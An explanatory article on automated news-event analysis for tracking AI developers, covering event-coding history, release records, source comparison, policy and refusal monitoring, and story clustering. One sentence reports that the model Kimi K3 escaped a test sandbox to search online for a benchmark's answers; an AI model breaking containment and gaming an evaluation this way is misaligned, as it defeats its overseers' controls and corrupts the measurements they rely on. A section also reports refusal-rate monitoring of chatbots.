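# Automated Event and Trend Analysis for Tracking AI Developers and Their Capabilities

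## What automated event analysis is and who applies it to AI developers

Automated event analysis is the use of software to find reports of specific events in a large stream of text, usually news, and turn them into data that people can count, check and compare. Political scientists built the first such systems to follow wars, protests and diplomacy. In artificial intelligence, a typical task is to detect a company's new model within a day of its release and work out what the release shows about the company's abilities.

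When a famous company releases a model, the release is fairly easy to notice because hundreds of articles appear within hours. Sorting the articles is harder, because most repeat the company's announcement, some are about an older model with a similar name, and some are predictions about a model that nobody outside the company has seen. Working out what can be learned from the release is harder still, and more articles do not necessarily help.

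An AI model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data to produce text, computer code, images or actions. Training stores what the model has learned in billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models of its time. These companies mostly keep the weights private and let customers use the models over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, so outsiders can test it without asking the developer. An internal model is one that a developer uses itself but has not released. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred programming problems, with a fixed scoring method, and it lets people compare models from different companies.

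### From articles to records

"Event" has a narrow meaning here, taken from Topic Detection and Tracking, a 1990s research programme sponsored by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Allan, Carbonell and colleagues (1998), in *Topic Detection and Tracking Pilot Study Final Report*, defined an event as "some unique thing that happens at some point in time". The eruption of Mount Pinatubo on June 15, 1991 is an event, whereas volcanic eruption in general is a class of events. By the same rule, the release of one model is one event, however many articles report it.

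A story cluster is the set of articles that a system judges to report the same event. The judgment can go wrong in both directions: the system may split one release into two clusters, or merge the releases of two rivals that happened on the same afternoon. From the cluster the system then fills in an event record, a structured entry with a fixed set of fields. Suppose an invented developer, Northlake, releases a model called Heron 3 on a Tuesday, and 300 articles follow. A good system produces one cluster and one record:

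| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | Northlake |
| Action | Releases a model |
| Object | Heron 3 |
| Dates | Event: Tuesday; first report: Tuesday |
| Sources | Northlake's release page; 300 articles |
| Confidence | 0.95 |

The event data format comes from political science. *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues, 2023) describes event data as structured records of "who did what to whom", with an actor, a recipient, a location and a date. For a model release, the sources matter much more than the location, because 300 articles may all be based on a single company page.

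The record needs the date of the event as well as the date of the article. Schrodt (2010) warned in *Automated Production of High-Volume, Near-Real-Time Political Event Data* that commemorations of the Second World War could enter a database as new conflict between the United States, Germany and Japan. An anniversary article about the launch of ChatGPT could likewise be recorded as a new launch.

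A trend series is a quantity measured repeatedly over time, such as the number of articles per week that name Northlake, or the best score to date on a benchmark. Article counts call for some caution, because they can rise when the collection grows, even if nothing in the world has changed. Schrodt helped create GDELT, a worldwide event database. His slides about it, *GDELT* (2013), list among its difficulties an exponential rise in the base level of events after 2002 and news sources that changed significantly over time.

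### Announcement, happening, capability

It is easy to confuse whether a developer announced something, whether the announced event happened, and how capable the model is, because one headline about a release can seem to settle all three.

Political event coding has long had rules for distinguishing announced actions from completed ones. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Algerian activist and a hunger strike against abuses by the security forces. If he announces the strike, the correct code is "threaten". If he stages it, the code is "protest", and if he ends it after negotiations, "yield". The actors are the same and the wording is similar, but each event gets a different code, and "yield" counts as cooperation. A monitor of AI developers needs a similar rule to separate "Northlake will release Heron 3 in the spring" from "Northlake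 has released Heron 3" and "Northlake has withdrawn Heron 3".

An event record can be correct even when the model's capability remains unknown. An article reporting that Heron 3 beats every rival at programming is good evidence that Northlake made the claim. Whether the claim is true depends on the benchmark, how Northlake ran it, and whether anyone else got the same score. A second article repeating the first adds no information about any of these.

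### Precision, recall and base rate

Precision is the share of the items a system flags that are relevant. If a system flags 50 articles as reports of a model release and 40 of them are, its precision is 80%.

Recall is the share of the relevant items that the system flags. If the stream held 100 reports of model releases and the system found those 40, its recall is 40%. There is a tradeoff between recall and precision. A system that flags everything has perfect recall but very poor precision. Recall measured on a stream of articles also leaves out whatever no article reports, most obviously internal models. David Lazer, a political scientist who has tested such systems, told Northeastern University that an event missing from newspapers and similar outlets will be missing from the databases too, however important it is.

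The base rate is the share of items that are relevant before any filtering, and it affects a filter's precision more than newcomers tend to expect. El Ouadi and Beskow (2026), in *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT*, counted 96.4 million articles in GDELT for the first half of 2023, or more than half a million a day. If 500 out of 500,000 articles in a day report a release by a frontier developer, the base rate is 0.1%. A filter that catches 90% of the relevant articles and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would then flag 450 relevant articles and 4,995 irrelevant ones, for a precision of about 8%. On a chosen list of outlets where 500 out of 5,000 articles are relevant, the same filter would flag 450 relevant articles and 45 irrelevant ones, for a precision of 91%.

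### From student coders to language models

People compiled event records by hand before software automated the work. In the 1960s Charles McClelland started the World Event/Interaction Survey, a collection of interactions between states that coders gathered from newspapers. Edward Azar's Conflict and Peace Data Bank followed. *KEDS* (Schrodt, Davis and Weddle, 1994) describes the coders as "legions of bored undergraduates" and master's students who leafed through the *New York Times*.

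Their Kansas Event Data System, or KEDS, replaced the students with a program that coded the opening sentences of Reuters reports. It looked up each word in dictionaries of actors and verbs, then simplified the grammar by linking "he" or "they" to an actor and removing short asides between commas. Then it searched for a known verb pattern. It coded "accept" followed by "proposal" as agreement and gave "accept" followed by "charges" a different code. The first actor in the sentence usually became the source of the action, and the next different actor after the verb became its target, so "Israel accused Syria" gave a complete record. KEDS produced about 60,000 events covering twelve years in the Middle East. It made mistakes because it matched letters. In the news for November 1993, for example, it found the verb "beat" in Beaty, the surname of an American businessman whom Iraq had just released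 from prison.

KEDS treated each report separately, whereas the Topic Detection and Tracking researchers wanted to know which reports belonged together and whether software could recognise the first report of something new. Their pilot study of 1996–97 used 15,863 stories from Reuters and CNN, in which people had marked every mention of 25 chosen events. In the hardest test, the system had to decide on each story before seeing the next one. In the best run Allan and colleagues report, recall was 50% and precision 45%. A monitor with a whole day to notice a release has an easier job because, as the researchers noted, two or three closely related stories that arrive together and resemble nothing earlier would be a very good sign of breaking news. However, *Taking Topic Detection From Evaluation to Practice*, by Allan, Harding and colleagues, reports that the approach behind their best test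 results produced "garbage" clusters in a real deployment, and that they had to go back to a different one.

Automated event coding reached a large scale with ICEWS, a crisis early-warning system that DARPA funded. Schrodt describes coding some 26 million sentences from 8 million stories, which took the computer six minutes. People still had to build the dictionaries, and the list of actors grew from about 1,000 to about 20,000 entries. Irrelevant stories were a constant problem. An early search for news about the country of Jordan returned many basketball stories because Michael Jordan was at his peak, and World Cup reports described nations "battling" each other. AI developers' product names can cause the same confusion, because Gemini is also a star sign, Claude a first name and Llama an animal.

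GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, made this kind of data available to everyone in 2013. *The Datasets of GDELT as of February 2016* (GDELT Project, 2016) says it is updated every 15 minutes from outlets in 100 languages. Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016, *Science*) took the 344,481 GDELT protest records that had a working link and removed duplicates, old news, planned protests and articles about something else. Only 21% of the links pointed to a true protest event. ICEWS did better, with about 80% of its keyword-filtered records counting as protests, but it also recorded some events more than once. Part of GDELT's low figure comes from duplication, which good clustering can fix, and the rest comes from misreading. The two systems' daily protest counts were only weakly correlated across Latin America, at 0.317, but they agreed much better on large surges, such as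 the Venezuelan protests of early 2014. That is mildly encouraging for tracking big model releases, but less so for small ones.

Dictionaries were the weak point because a phrase missing from the list produced no event. Halterman and colleagues cite a comparison with human coding in which one dictionary-based dataset found between 0% and 30% of the events for five types of protest and violence in Nigeria. Dictionaries also could not easily account for context, such as whether an aid convoy or an armoured column had "rolled into town". Halterman and colleagues instead used transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and trained them on labelled examples. Schrodt estimates that each category needs 250 to 500 examples. The resulting dataset, POLECAT, replaced ICEWS in April 2023. Its system processes several hundred words at a time, so it is less likely to count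 an event again in each sentence that mentions it. It also tends to detect events that the text does not describe, so Halterman and colleagues publish only the classifications above a high score.

General-purpose language models don't need labelled examples, since a user can give them the coding rules in plain English. He and colleagues tested this with four small open-weight models. Given only the names of 15 categories, the models averaged 0.457 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and gives every category equal weight. With full definitions, worked examples and rules for hard cases, they reached 0.633. An older, specialised system with hand-written rules for distinguishing promises from actions scored 0.824 on the same task. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the rulebook's entries without changing their wording, 21.2% of the answers changed.

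These models had seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a well-funded monitor could achieve today. The reversal test is still worth copying because it is easy to run and needs no correct answers to compare against. The small models scored 0.893 without a rulebook when choosing only between cooperation and conflict, but they struggled with fine coding. Recognising that an article concerns a model release is probably similar to the easier task, while telling a planned release from a completed one is closer to fine coding.

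### Who wants this for AI

Wang and colleagues pointed out that similar coding schemes could cover almost any interaction in the news, including transactions between businesses. At least one technical field already works this way. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database* uses GDELT's news feeds to find candidate events. It therefore depends on GDELT, and a GDELT outage in June 2025 left the database an estimated 40 to 60 records short for that month.

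Four groups have reason to apply the method to AI developers. Forecasters, such as the group Sentinel, need prompt, dated facts to update their probabilities and settle old predictions. Governments want early notice of what domestic and foreign companies can build, and their sources range from the OECD's news-based AI incident monitor to CIA briefings. Watchdog groups want to know whether a developer that promised safety tests before each release has published them. Developers watch their rivals to time their own releases and judge their lead, and they can compare a rival's new model with internal models that outsiders haven't seen.

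## Choosing what to watch and which sources to read

Two people can follow the same developer and need to track different events because they have different decisions to make. A bank's security team may want to know when criminals could run a new model on their own computers, outside the developer's control. A rival's sales team wants to know when customers can start paying for it. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI gave customers access to its large model Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. The press used the verb "releases" for both events. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) covered the first, and *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) covered the second.

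### From a decision to a list of event types

The designer of a monitor can start with the decision it will inform, then work out what information that decision requires. Suppose the bank's security team must decide when to speed up its software repairs. It needs to know whether outsiders can download a model, how good the model is at exploiting software flaws, and whether anyone has already misused it. That requires records of weight releases, hacking benchmarks and incidents. The team can leave out news such as a developer hiring a new finance chief, which would not affect the repair schedule. An investor might instead track executive hires and leave out the hacking benchmarks.

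It helps to write down, for each event type, what somebody would do differently on the day a record arrived. If the answer is nothing, the type can go into a weekly count or be dropped. Nine types cover most of what people ask about frontier developers:

| Event type | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Customers can use or download a model | A teaser video or a promised date |
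| Restricted release | Only approved organisations get access | A waiting list that is open to everyone |
| Withdrawal | Access ends for some or all users | A brief outage |
| Benchmark claim | Someone publishes a new score for a named model | An article repeating the score |
| Compute deal | A developer signs for chips or data-centre capacity | Reported talks |
| Funding | Investors commit money | A rumoured valuation |
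| Senior hire or departure | A named leader joins or leaves | A new title for the same job |
| Policy change | A developer changes its terms, its safety policy or what its models will do | A new date on an unchanged page |
| Incident | A model or its developer causes harm or breaks a set limit | A warning that this might happen |

The third column takes the most work because headlines obscure these distinctions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, lists earlier notices about the Fable models. One is headed "Claude Fable 5 is rolling out", which looks like a release, but its text announces restored access to a model that had become unavailable. A scheme without a category for restored access would count Fable 5 twice. The reason for a withdrawal also deserves its own field, since a developer's change of mind and a government order call for different responses. Gangwar (2026), in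 *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, attributes earlier withdrawals of Fable and Mythos models to government directives.

One page can also produce several records. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi blog covers a release, a set of benchmark claims and a promise to publish the weights. It also describes a policy decision to remove hacking-related material from the training data. Constantin's article adds two older events as background. In August, the earlier model Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to look for a benchmark's answers online. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. A system that gave every event in the article the article's date would wrongly place the sandbox escape in October. A system should also record the July event as an accusation, not as a chip violation.

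### What CAMEO offers, and where it stops

A coding scheme is a list of event categories with rules for assigning events to them. The best-known one in political science is CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), which GDELT uses. Deborah Gerner, Philip Schrodt and others began work on it at the University of Kansas in 2000, partly because of known weaknesses in McClelland's older scheme. They designed it mainly to record how states behave toward one another, with particular attention to outside mediators in international and ethnic conflicts.

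CAMEO has twenty main categories, from "make public statement" to "use unconventional mass violence". Longer codes give more detail. Code 14 means protest, 141 means a demonstration or rally, and 1411 means a demonstration for a change of leadership. A coder who knows only that people protested can stop at 14, and an analyst can later count every event whose code starts with 14. Actor codes are made of three-letter blocks, so USAGOV stands for the US government.

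Both ideas are worth copying for tracking AI developers. A release could have subtypes for hosted access, public weights and restored access, and when the subtype is unclear, the system could record just a release. This fallback also fits the finding by He and colleagues that their small language models did far better at coarse choices than at fine ones. An actor list could link Moonshot AI to its Chinese name, 月之暗面, and to Kimi, a brand name that many articles use for the company.

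CAMEO's verb categories are of little use here. Eight of the twenty main categories run from threats through broken relations to mass violence, and none of the twenty covers putting a product on sale. A model release would probably be coded as "make public statement", along with every interview and blog post the company gave that week. Each event is also supposed to have a target, as when one government accuses another. Moonshot released its model to anyone who wanted it, so a coder would have to leave the target blank or invent one. A compute deal fits better because CAMEO has a code for signing a formal agreement. But that code has no place for the number of chips or the delivery date, which are the main reasons to record the deal.

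### Two records and a time zone

A first-hand source is a page published by the organization that did, measured or decided what the page reports. A derivative report repeats another report without new evidence. For the October release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first-hand source is Moonshot's announcement, which has no printed date. Constantin dated it to Friday, October 23, but AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) dated it to Saturday, October 24.

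Both can be right, because Constantin's article appeared at 18:19 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on Friday, October 23, when it was already 2:19 on Saturday morning in Beijing. If Moonshot published after midnight in Beijing, it did so between 16:00 and 18:19 UTC.

The time zone even affects whether Moonshot released the weights on time. The company had promised them "by Nov 4". *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home, reported at 8:00 on November 5, Beijing time, that Moonshot had published the weights that day. 8:00 in Beijing is midnight UTC, so the weights came out during the last eight hours of November 4 UTC. A monitor would mark the release as on time if it stores UTC dates, but a day late if it stores Beijing dates. The first-hand source is Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's page on Hugging Face,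 where developers publish weights for others to download.

Since an event is one happening, the model needs two linked records. The confidence figures below are illustrative, and they cover only whether the event took place as coded:

| Field | Hosted release | Weights release |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Moonshot AI | Moonshot AI |
| Action | Releases a model in its apps and API | Releases a model's weights |
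| Object | Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a faster Highspeed variant | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion parameters |
| Event date, UTC | October 23, 2026 | November 4, 2026 |
| Event date, Beijing | October 24, 2026 | November 5, 2026 |
| Earliest article collected | Constantin, October 23, 18:19 UTC | 问舟, November 5, 00:00 UTC |
| First-hand source | Announcement on the Kimi blog | Moonshot AI page on Hugging Face |
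| Other report | AsiaOne | TechNode |
| Promise | Weights by November 4 | Kept, by UTC |
| Attached claim | 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test; Moonshot's own figure | None |
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An API, in the first column, is an interface through which customers' programs send requests to a model on the developer's computers.

Moonshot habitually leaves a gap between releasing a model and publishing its weights. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), dated July 18, said that Kimi K3 was released on July 16 and was the world's largest open-source model. The weights were not due until July 27, according to the countdown on Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026). Anyone relying on the Beijing page would have assumed that independent copies of K3 could exist eleven days too early.

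Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote of the October announcement that "open-weight" was only an intention until the weights appeared, and that nobody outside Moonshot could check its numbers. The first point is correct, but the second goes a little too far, because anyone with API access could already have run the model on a public test. Outsiders could not repeat Moonshot's comparison with an unreleased version, whose training data kept the hacking material cut from the released one. They still can't, because Moonshot published the weights of only one of the two. Someone who has the weights may also be unable to run them. 问舟 estimates that the files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, which is too much for almost any single consumer machine, so the bank's security team should probably worry more about well-funded criminals than about teenagers.

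### One model under two names

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are "the same underlying model" according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. A monitor would record two new models that day if it counted names, but only one if it counted trained models. If it tracked access, it would record two events, a general release and a restricted one.

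The names cause more trouble when a program collects benchmark scores. In the benchmark table on Anthropic's product page, the Fable 5.2 column lists 76.3% for CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, with a small note that the score belongs to Mythos 5.2. A program that matched scores to column headings would give Fable a score that Anthropic measured on Mythos, the version without Fable's safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the table gives both scores, 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, so confusing the two would matter much less.

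A different model may answer a request sent to Fable. According to the product page, in most Claude applications, cybersecurity questions that trip the safeguards go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and biology questions go to Opus 5. An outside test of Fable's biology knowledge could therefore be partly a test of Opus 5. Moonshot's comparison table, which 问舟 reproduces, labels its entry for the previous version "Claude Fable 5.1 (max, w/ fallback)" to record both the effort setting and the rerouting.

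A workable record gives each trained model a permanent identifier and links it to every name, access rule and setting under which people encounter the model. Aliases often appear before the official name. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was "kimi-k3-1" in Moonshot's systems and "Kimi K3.1" in a teaser video, and it may have been "Kibitz" on a public testing site. The monitor should keep uncertain aliases as separate entries with a tentative link, because undoing a mistaken merge later means sorting through every score attached to the merged entry.

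### Comparing the sources

Traces of Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared for a month before its release, so it gives a fair idea of how early each kind of source can be. The first trace was a rumour. 新浪网's *月之暗面最强AI* (2026), a September 24 page on the Chinese portal Sina, predicted an October launch with three reasoning-effort settings. It credited IT Home, which credited the English-language site Wccftech, which relied on a social media account, so all three reports, across two languages, came from one source.

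Four days later, developers noticed the identifier "kimi-k3-1" in the registry behind Moonshot's API and found that it responded to requests. *月之暗面Kimi K3.1模型前端标识泄露，预计将在近期发布* (2026), another IT Home report, appeared on the portal Phoenix (凤凰网) on the evening of September 28. TechNode's English account, *Kimi K3.1 identifier reportedly surfaces in Moonshot API registry* (2026), followed about seventeen hours later. This was 25 days before the release.

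On October 19 a change to SGLang, open-source software for running language models, added support for Kimi K3.1. 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3.1要来了！月之暗面发布预热视频*, a Chinese report on the teaser, noted that the code allowed four effort settings, not the three that the September reports had expected. The rumour therefore seems to have been about as accurate as one should expect, right about the month but wrong about the number of effort settings.

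On October 22, the anonymous model Kibitz appeared on Arena, a site where people compare models. According to 凤凰网's *Kimi K3.1藏不住了* (2026), an account that tracks AI models tested how Kibitz split text into tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, and the pattern matched Moonshot's Kimi family. The match is decent evidence that Moonshot developed Kibitz but little evidence of which version it is, since related models often share a tokenizer.

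The table summarises how the main types of source compare. The ratings are rough judgments and will vary with the developer:

| Source type | Speed | Coverage | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News aggregators | Minutes to hours after an announcement | Wide, but thin for small developers | Low, because many articles share one origin | Cheap to collect, expensive to filter |
| Developers' blogs and changelogs | Immediate | What the developer chooses to publish | None | Low |
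| Model-hosting sites | Immediate or slightly early | Mostly open-weight models | Developers write the pages, but outsiders can test the files | Low |
| arXiv | Weeks or months after the work | Methods and tests, few business facts | Mixed | Moderate |
| Company filings | Weeks or months | Money, contracts and risks, mainly at listed companies | Companies write them under legal penalties | Moderate |
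| Forums and public code | Sometimes weeks early | Patchy | High, but many authors are anonymous | High, because people must check the finds |
| Chinese-language outlets | Often hours ahead on Chinese developers | Strong on China | Mixed, with a lot of reposting | Translation and local knowledge |

Developers' own pages are the natural main source, since they are fast, cheap and precise about names. However, they don't help with topics the developer would rather not discuss, and their changelogs contain many trivial entries. Releasebot's *Kimi Release Notes*, for example, had gathered 263 notes from 62 sources by November 30, 2026, and the latest reported a new switch in the experimental settings of a coding tool's test version. Releasebot's date format is worth borrowing. It stores the date given by the source, the date Releasebot first saw the note and the date it last modified the entry.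 An analyst can use these dates to tell a late discovery from a late announcement and to notice when an old entry has been edited.

arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, has a volume problem. UNU's *Stop Drowning in AI Information*, a United Nations University page about a tool that writes AI news digests, counted 115,471 AI papers there from January 2025 to February 8, 2026. That averages about 286 a day. If an abstract runs to 300 tokens, a program could read a day's abstracts with Claude Fable 5.2 for about 70 cents, at the listed price of $8 per million input tokens. Full papers of 15,000 tokens each would cost about $34 a day, or roughly $12,500 a year. Reading all the abstracts and only the papers that name a tracked developer seems a sensible compromise, and a cheaper model could do the first pass.

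Chinese-language outlets are worth reading for anyone who tracks Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba, and seventeen hours is a useful head start. However, the site that hosts an article is often not the outlet that wrote it. According to a notice under the Phoenix page about the API registry, a user uploaded the text and the portal only stores it. The record should therefore name IT Home, or the monitor will treat Phoenix and IT Home as two independent sources. DoNews' *Kimi K3.1模型临近发布，开发者社区热议* (2026) is even further removed from the evidence. It is a news flash about the teaser that repeats the earlier clues, and a disclaimer at the bottom states that an AI model generated it. Such texts take almost no effort to produce, so the number of articles about a rumour is becoming an even poorer guide to whether it is true.

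Forums and code repositories gave the earliest hard evidence in this case. They also produce many false leads, and even a real identifier in a registry may belong to a model that its developer later cancels or renames. A monitor can use these sources to raise its estimated probability of a release and alert a person, but wait for a first-hand page before recording the release. News is most useful for what developers leave out of their own pages, such as senior departures, accusations and incidents.

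### Watching pages and models for changes

Some changes produce no article. For example, a developer can rewrite its usage policy without telling anyone. A page-change monitor can catch this by fetching the page on a schedule, removing menus and other unrelated text, storing the rest and comparing it with the previous version. Removing unrelated text takes care. The DoNews page about Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 also shows a headline about a funding round at DeepSeek, which a poorly designed program could attribute to Moonshot.

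The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, runs a monitor named Watchtower that tracks changes to AI companies' policies. Open Terms Archive does similar work on the legal terms of many online services. Its first collection on generative AI began as a project at the Sciences Po law school clinic and was later taken over by volunteers. It covered 141 documents from 48 services, checked twice a day, from September 26, 2023 to December 1, 2025. A newer collection, *genai eu*, started on November 11, 2025 and follows 56 documents from 12 major providers, also twice a day. It covers a quarter as many services but more documents for each, nearly five instead of about three, which is probably a good trade for tracking frontier developers. If a monthly count of policy changes doesn't treat the switch as a break in the series, the industry will seem to have made fewer changes from December 2025 simply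 because fewer documents were being tracked.

Detecting a change does not establish how important it is. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory*, a commercial service that tracks 59 AI platforms, rated xAI's terms of service "high" after the name in them changed from xAI to SpaceXSI. It rated a Cursor privacy policy "medium" after the policy's date moved from September 29 to October 11, 2026. The name change matters a lot for the monitor's list of actors, but the terms may otherwise be the same for customers. A new date can accompany a substantial revision or a punctuation fix, and finding out which requires comparing the two texts.

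Page monitors also need a list of pages that should exist. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index by an organisation that evaluates AI models, linked to published policies from twelve companies as of March 2025. It also listed six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had signed the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024 but had not yet published a safety framework. A program can't compare versions of an unpublished page, but it can search each company's site every week for a first version and record how long the company has gone without one.

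A developer can also change how a model behaves without editing any page. To notice this, an observer has to ask the model the same questions repeatedly. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, a system that does this to track when models refuse requests. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, which polls Americans on public issues, and added 20 topics that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They gathered 3,121 Wikipedia pages for these topics, fixed each page to one version so that later edits could not affect the results, and had the pages translated into Chinese.

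Every two weeks, the system sent each page, preceded by the words "repeat after me", to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and to DeepSeek's chatbot. It also sent DeepSeek the Chinese versions. Repeating an encyclopedia page takes no knowledge, so a refusal should reflect the rules around the model more than its ability. The system identified refusals by looking for error codes and phrases such as "I can't comply with". In the first run, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals were due to page length. From mid-August 2025, the system cut pages refused for length to 19,000 characters and tried again. Once a week, it also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter for harmful text.

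In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, which fits OpenAI's statement that the newer model refuses less. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but about 31% on topics censored in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. GPT-5's rate may be lower than GPT-4.1's partly because it more often offers a summary or leaves out a passage, and Dai and colleagues do not count such answers as refusals. They also do not count answers in which DeepSeek replaces a text about Taiwan with one that describes the island as an "inalienable part of China".

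The system also picked up changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% shortly afterwards. Each topic has only about ten pages, so a few refusals can change the percentage a lot. GPT-5's increase on abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

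A model can answer the same request differently each time, so Dai and colleagues repeated some requests to GPT-4.1 a hundred times each. The model explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and "History of abortion" every time, and it never refused the control page, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular runs had never recorded a refusal of that page. A single request per page can therefore miss a refusal that happens three times out of four. The researchers conclude that abortion refusals probably increased. The repeats show that the refusals were stable in September, but the researchers had no matching repeats from August, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The cause is even less certain. Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about a connection to a bill on abortion medication that Texas legislators passed on September 3.

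A jump also means more when the model is usually consistent. Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 sometimes answered and sometimes refused on 173 of the pages (5.55%), while DeepSeek in Chinese did so on 3. A sudden change on five pages would therefore be remarkable for DeepSeek in Chinese but fairly ordinary for GPT-4.1.

The same design could reveal unannounced changes in ability if the monitor replaced the Wikipedia pages with a fixed set of programming problems. It needs upkeep, since moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 required an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases. One run cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, and Dai and colleagues estimate $11,180 to $14,300 for a year of weekly runs. Sending every request a hundred times would raise the annual cost above a million dollars. Sending each page once and repeating only those whose result has changed would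 cost far less. For example, repeating four such pages a hundred times takes 400 requests, about 13% of a normal run. Measuring the size of a change would also require running the same hundred repeats on a small fixed sample of pages before any change occurs.

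## Detecting events and trends in a stream of articles

After its sources and event types are chosen, a monitor has to turn thousands of articles a day into a short list of events. The usual order is to collect the articles, remove duplicates, represent each text as numbers, compare the numbers, group the articles into story clusters, classify each cluster, extract the fields of the event record, and merge the record with events already in the system. Mistakes in one step carry into later steps, so if the system splits the articles about one release into two clusters, even a perfect classifier will report two releases.

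### From articles to story clusters

A collector stores the cleaned text of each article with its address, outlet, publication time and retrieval time. Exact copies are easy to find because identical texts produce the same hash, a short code that a program calculates from the text. But news sites often change the headline of an agency report or cut its last paragraph. To catch these near-copies, a program can split each article into overlapping runs of five words, then divide the number of runs that two articles share by the total number of distinct runs across both. If they share 380 runs out of 400, the result is 0.95, and one is almost certainly a copy of the other. Linking the copy to the original is better than deleting it, because the number of copies later helps to judge how many independent reports there are.

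GDELT removes duplicates later, from its finished records. According to *Machine coded events data and hand-coded data* (2014), it drops records that have the same date, acting party, target and event code as another, about 20% of the initial total. A release monitor that copied this rule would need to compare model names as well. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the same day, and neither release had a target, so GDELT's rule would delete one of the two records. The rule would also keep a duplicate if an article dated the release a day late.

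Next, a neural network turns each article into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If embeddings had three numbers instead of a thousand, (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) would have a similarity of 1, although the second is twice as long as the first. The similarity of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) would be 0.2.

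Two articles can be similar without reporting the same event. Škvorc, Ivačič and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time News Story Identification*, give the example of two sports events, one in Paris and one in Berlin. Rival developers' releases pose the same problem, since most announcements promise better coding, better reasoning and a lower price. The researchers added a second embedding, made only from the names of people, places and organisations in the article. This raised the system's accuracy in recognising articles that belonged to no larger story from 72.0% to 76.8%. But when the system grouped the other articles, its agreement with human labels fell from 0.838 to 0.791, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They concluded that a system should use names to set aside the isolated articles, then group the rest by their text.

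Stories covered by only one article are very common. The researchers' test set, ten days of Slovenian news, had 6,400 articles about 4,028 stories, of which 3,199 had a single article and only 40 had more than ten. A monitor that requires three articles before it opens a record will rarely miss an OpenAI release, but it could easily miss one from a small laboratory.

A live system also has to assign each article to a cluster before the next one arrives. In the simplest method, it compares the new article with the average embedding of each recent cluster. If the highest similarity is above a threshold, the article joins that cluster, and otherwise it starts a new one. A threshold that is too low merges rival releases into one cluster, while one that is too high splits a single release into several.

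In the Slovenian test, live methods were much less accurate than a method that had all the articles at once, which scored 0.838 but only had to group stories with at least two articles. Two live methods, DBSTREAM and TextClust, scored 0.162 and 0.172. Combining them with BERTopic, a topic-modelling program, raised their scores to 0.398 and 0.355. They often created several clusters for one story and never joined them, so Škvorc and colleagues added a step that runs after each day's articles and merges clusters with similar topic keywords. The best version took its keywords from the names in the articles and scored 0.569. Merging clusters by their average embeddings was less useful, as it lowered the score in all three tests with DBSTREAM and raised it in two of the three with TextClust.

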